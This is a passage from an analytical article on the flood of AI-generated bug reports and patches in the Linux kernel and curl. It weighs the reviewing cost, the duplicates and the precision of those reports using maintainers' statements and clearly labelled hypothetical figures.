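Kroah-Hartman counted the wrong fixes in the AI's raw output, before any mailing list had reviewed it, so a third of the fixes being wrong doesn't mean that a third of the changes in a released kernel will be. The share of bad fixes that reach users depends on how many the reviewers catch, which his experiment didn't test.

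A reader called gweihir raised a different objection, that the important question is which bugs the tools miss. If they miss many, people still have to do a full review, which doesn't get much faster when there are fewer bugs left to find. This argument is strong for new patches, because Sashiko missed nearly half of the known bugs in its own test. A maintainer who skipped a patch because Sashiko had found nothing would be taking a real risk.

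The objection is weaker for old code, which is presumably what Kroah-Hartman's tool was searching. Nobody was going to reread millions of lines of kernel code by hand. If a tool finds 60 problems there and misses 600, developers are still better off, as long as they don't assume the rest of the code is clean.

Another Slashdot reader suggested improving static analysis tools instead. These check source code against fixed rules without running it, and the reader thought they could find more bugs if developers tolerated more false alarms. That might work for unchecked return values, where the rule is easy to state. It would be harder for the ksmbd bug with the missing third number, because a tool would need a rule based on what the numbers in that identifier mean.

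### What sixty patches cost to check

The dispute over cost is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a maintainer receives 60 AI patches, spends 20 minutes checking each, and finds that a third are wrong. The 20 minutes is an invented figure, and so are the other times in this table:

| Hypothetical batch of 60 | Total checking time | Different right fixes | Time per right fix |
|---|---|---|---|
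| All different, 20 minutes each | 20 hours | 40 | 30 minutes |
| Wrong ones obvious, 2 minutes each | 14 hours | 40 | 21 minutes |
| Wrong ones convincing, 60 minutes each | 33 hours 20 minutes | 40 | 50 minutes |
| Half are duplicates, spotted in 5 minutes each | 12 hours 30 minutes | 20 | about 38 minutes |
| Half are duplicates, checked in full | 20 hours | 20 | 60 minutes |

In the simplest case, the maintainer spends half an hour on each correct fix. That saves time if finding and fixing the bug by hand would have taken two hours, but it is a poor use of time if the bug would never have bothered anyone.

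LainTouko's argument depends on something like the second row, where bad suggestions are quick to discard, as obvious slop is. But as the tools improve, their remaining mistakes may get harder to spot. A patch that stops a crash but takes two locks in the wrong order could easily need an hour of review, and 20 patches like that would take more time than the 40 correct ones. A tool could therefore get better at writing patches and still leave maintainers with more work for each mistake.

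Duplicates can also waste a maintainer's time, but they don't lower precision. In the last two rows, exactly two-thirds of the patches are still right, but half of the right ones repeat a fix the maintainer already has. If the maintainer doesn't recognise the repeats, the time per useful fix doubles.

The table also doesn't show who does the work. Kroah-Hartman typed the prompt and presumably checked the results, so the bad patches took up nobody else's time. A stranger who sends all 60 patches to a mailing list might spend five minutes on them and leave other people with 20 hours of checking.

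If the stranger checked the patches first and sent only the 40 right ones, the maintainers' share would fall to 13 hours and 20 minutes. The total work would rise, since the sender would spend 20 hours and the maintainers would still check every patch they received. But the kernel has many more potential senders than maintainers, so moving work to the senders makes sense even if some patches are checked twice.

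### Duplicate reports on the security list

In a 17 May message quoted by Slashdot, Torvalds complained that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable and blamed "enormous duplication" by people finding the same bugs with the same tools.

He argued that keeping the reports private made the duplication worse because people reporting bugs couldn't see what others had already sent. If ten people can find a flaw in a day with widely available tools, there is little secrecy left to protect, and the security officers have to answer ten emails about it.

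When Kroah-Hartman praised AI reports in March, he was talking about how many were correct, which is compatible with Torvalds's complaint about duplicates. If ten people report the same real bug, all ten reports are correct, but nine are useless to the person reading them.

One anonymous Slashdot commenter thought the project should just get a bug-reporting system that handles duplicates. The commenter worried that people wouldn't report a bug because they wrongly assumed someone else had. This reasonable concern supports moving the reports to public lists, where people can check for existing reports before sending their own. A better system would still leave some work, because two reports of one bug may describe different symptoms, and someone has to notice that they share a cause.

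Torvalds asked people who used AI to read the documentation, write a patch and add something of their own to the tool's output. In PC Gamer's *The continued flood of AI reports*, the writer guessed that the kernel team might eventually build a filter, perhaps an AI one, to reject any report without a proposed fix. Such a filter probably wouldn't help much on its own, because anyone with an LLM could get past it. Kroah-Hartman's tool attached a fix to all 60 of its findings, including the 20 it got wrong. The useful part of Torvalds's request is that people understand what they submit, which is much harder to check automatically.

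Maintainers also lose time when the sender disappears. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* reports that Torvalds said at the Open Source Summit in May that floods of AI reports could burn out small teams, especially when the person reporting a bug never answers questions about it. Jonathan Corbet described a newcomer who sent a large set of machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation, then didn't reply when reviewers asked some sharp questions. Corbet observed that someone who had written that many pages by hand would once have cared enough to defend them.

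### Curl and the end of its bounty

The curl project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws but also gave people a reason to send bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped the payments early in 2026 because fewer than 5% of the AI-generated submissions were valid, according to AI Beat. This figure is second-hand and covers security reports, so we can't compare it directly with the two-thirds of patches that Kroah-Hartman called right.

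The time needed to find each valid report rises quickly when precision is low. At 5% precision, a batch of 60 reports would contain three valid ones. If each report took 20 minutes to check, the team would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes for every valid report.

The curl project had apparently seen the same improvement as the kernel, although AI Beat offered curl as a counterexample. On 26 March, when Kroah-Hartman mentioned his interview in the social media discussion hanno had started, someone writing on behalf of curl agreed with him and reported "lots of accurate finds" made with AI tools.

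The bounty may explain part of the difference between curl's earlier and later experience, since paying for valid reports encourages people to send many and hope that one succeeds. It can't explain all of it. As AI Beat itself pointed out, the kernel's security list pays no bounty but also received slop in 2025 and good reports in 2026. Better tools or more careful users must have played some part in both projects.

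Neither curl statement includes a count of reports, and both date from the first months of the year. They are good evidence that the improvement had reached beyond the kernel by March, but they can't show whether curl's reports stayed good through the autumn or whether curl, like the kernel, then had trouble with duplicates.

### Networking and memory management

Some kernel groups had far more AI reports and patches to deal with than others. Kroah-Hartman wrote in the abstract for his keynote at Netdev, a conference for Linux networking developers, that networking was "taking the brunt" of a flood of supposed security reports.

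The networking maintainers agreed. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," Jakub Kicinski, one of them, wrote in an email on 18 August, which davidgerard quoted on the kernel developers' social network. His one hopeful point was that Meta had helped provide enough LLM access for several of the most advanced models to review each patch, which he said eliminated some hallucinations.

The quoted part of the email doesn't explain how the maintainers combine the models' answers. The simplest method would be to trust only complaints that two models make independently. Suppose each model wrongly flags about 20% of good patches and catches half of the bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only about 4% of good patches, but they will also both catch only 25% of the bad ones. The models have probably learned from much of the same code, so they will share some mistakes and the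 benefit will be smaller. A maintainer could instead read every complaint from either model, which would catch more bugs but produce more false alarms.

Kicinski also wanted LLMs to take over routine work, such as tracking patches, responding to common submission mistakes and editing commit messages. They might even apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed. Corbet replied to davidgerard's post by asking, "What could possibly go wrong?" Another commenter brought up XZ Utils, a compression tool in which a contributor hid a backdoor after years of earning its maintainer's trust.

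Much of the reaction was hostile. One pseudonymous commenter compared the arrangement with Meta to a protection racket, in which the people causing the slop also sell the fix. This is an exaggeration, because other people sent the patches and Meta was helping the maintainers. But the maintainers are using AI to cope with work that AI created, and they could struggle if the free access ended.

Memory management lost some reviewing capacity in November. On the 10th, Stoakes sent four patches changing the kernel's list of who is responsible for which code. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux : un vétéran jette l'éponge* (2026), a French report, says that he gave up reviewing the core memory-management code, the code that reclaims memory when it runs short, and some related Rust code. He kept the areas where he was a maintainer. Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, who also work on memory management, were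 among those who supported him.

Stoakes wrote that the number of AI-generated patch series left him without the "bandwidth" to review anything outside his own areas. He told The Register that he had gone from seeing AI work about once a week to seeing it every day, and that it now made up "half of what I see in review". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reprinted the passage.

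This figure also changed when people repeated it. Goodtech's headline has Stoakes saying that half of what he sees is slop. He told The Register that half of what he saw involved AI, which is compatible with much of it being correct. He clearly thought a lot of it was bad, since the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him on the time wasted on "AI slop". But he gave no share of bad patches to compare with Kroah-Hartman's one-third. The Tom's Hardware headline could also give the impression that he had left memory management altogether.

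According to Goodtech, Stoakes had warned in July that 1,000 sloppy contributions kill a project when two or three people have to deal with them. At the invented rate of 20 minutes each, 1,000 patches would take about 333 hours, or nearly three full working weeks for each of three people.

Rejecting patches is also hard on reviewers personally. In another post, Stoakes complained that people had called him unpleasant for pushing back on AI slop, which he said was taking up "extremely limited time". Telling 20 people that their patches are wrong, and then arguing with some of them, is harder than deleting 20 bad suggestions from a chatbot, but a precision figure doesn't measure that difference.

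### Torvalds on the larger releases

Torvalds sees the same influx after maintainers have filtered it, and he has been more positive. In his announcement of *Linux 7.0* on 12 April, he suspected that AI tools would keep finding "corner cases", problems that occur only in unusual conditions, and that many small fixes might be the "new normal". Three weeks later he was again seeing more patches than usual, "probably due to AI tooling", according to LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026).

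At the Open Source Summit he estimated that the last two releases each had about 20% more commits (accepted changes) than was normal in previous years. He described AI-found bugs as "short-term pain", because developers fix them and the code ends up better. "The real problem is all the bugs you didn't find," he said. This is the best answer to people who object to the number of reports, since the bugs were in the kernel whether or not anyone reported them. It doesn't apply to duplicate reports or wrong fixes, which make work for developers without improving the code.

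By August the influx was keeping Linux releases busy late in the cycle, when they normally quieten down. Torvalds called the sixth release candidate of Linux 7.2 "huge", and the seventh wasn't small either. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* cites a count of more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors in the seventh. Torvalds said that AI review had led to many of these fixes and that nothing looked particularly scary.

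Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* quotes Phoronix on several critical and high-severity fixes to the hardware-monitoring code, and on a memory-management bug that could let the kernel use memory it had already freed. Phoronix linked the amount of activity to AI but didn't say which of these bugs AI had found.

TechRadar said that people had written the fixes and that AI had only found the bugs. That was probably true of many fixes, but contributors had been openly sending AI-assisted patches for months. In November, Torvalds called the fixes "AI fixes", which could mean that AI wrote them or that it found the bugs. Only fixes that AI wrote would be evidence of how well it writes patches.

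It is also hard to tell how much of the growth AI caused. Tony Luck, a kernel developer, calculated that 29% of the ordinary commits in the 7.2 cycle had a "Fixes:" tag, a new high, and asked whether AI bots were to blame, according to the small blog hyrax.dev. If AI were finding old bugs, we would expect more fixes, but AI tools might also just be better than people at remembering the tag. In September, when the second release candidate of Linux 7.3 was unusually large, Torvalds jokingly suggested that everyone blame AI. TNW pointed out that nobody had published a count.

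Torvalds doesn't seem to think that AI reports are very different from human ones. On the developers' social network, irogers quoted an email, apparently from him, that describes some AI reports as great, "finding really subtle and real bugs", and others as "very much not", much like bug reports from people. Earlier in the year he saw no point in discussing slop in the kernel documentation, according to PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop*. In October he called the idea of banning AI "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot.

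The comparison with human reports is reasonable for any single report. Stoakes's objection is about quantity, since a careless person could once write only a limited number of bad patches in a day.

Torvalds has also used AI for his own kernel work. *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (Prakash, 2026) reports that in August it helped him find a bug that needed only a one-line fix, but he had to start the machine 18 times. Much of the effort in such a case goes into finding the right line and testing it, so a count of finished patches would miss most of the work. In October he posted a patch that made one artificial speed test run 23 times faster. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* describes it as his first with AI assistance. Like Kroah-Hartman, he is an expert who can judge the output himself.

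### Whether the flood has peaked

On 8 November, Torvalds announced the second release candidate of Linux 7.4 and wrote that "various AI fixes" had driven much of it. He thought he would stop mentioning this in future announcements because "we can just take it for granted", as quoted in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026).

The size of the release had other causes too. Torvalds had been too busy to include some code in the first release candidate, so it went into the second. The first was already the largest in the kernel's history, but much of its size came from Coccinelle, an older tool that makes the same mechanical edit in many places and doesn't use an LLM. A very large release is therefore weak evidence of how much AI is contributing.

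BPF is the system for running small programs inside the kernel. Its lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and a sign that the tide "may" be starting to turn, though he thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* went further, again turning a remark about one part of the kernel into a stronger claim about AI-written code. It described BPF as seeing "more AI-written fixes than bug reports", but Torvalds's announcement, as other outlets quoted it, compares all BPF fixes with new reports and doesn't identify who or what wrote the fixes.

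If Starovoitov is right, the backlog of known BPF bugs should shrink. That would be progress, but fixes can outpace reports either because developers are fixing more bugs or because fewer reports are coming in. Reports could fall because AI tools have already found most of the easy bugs, and might then rise again when a better model comes out.

A shrinking backlog also doesn't mean less reviewing. If a part of the kernel has 200 known bugs and gets 30 new reports a week, and developers merge 40 correct fixes a week, the backlog falls by ten a week and disappears in 20 weeks. But if AI writes all the fixes and only two-thirds are correct, reviewers must check 60 patches a week. At 20 minutes each, that takes 20 hours a week for five months. So Torvalds could be right that the tide was turning, and Stoakes could also be right to have cut back his reviewing in the same week.
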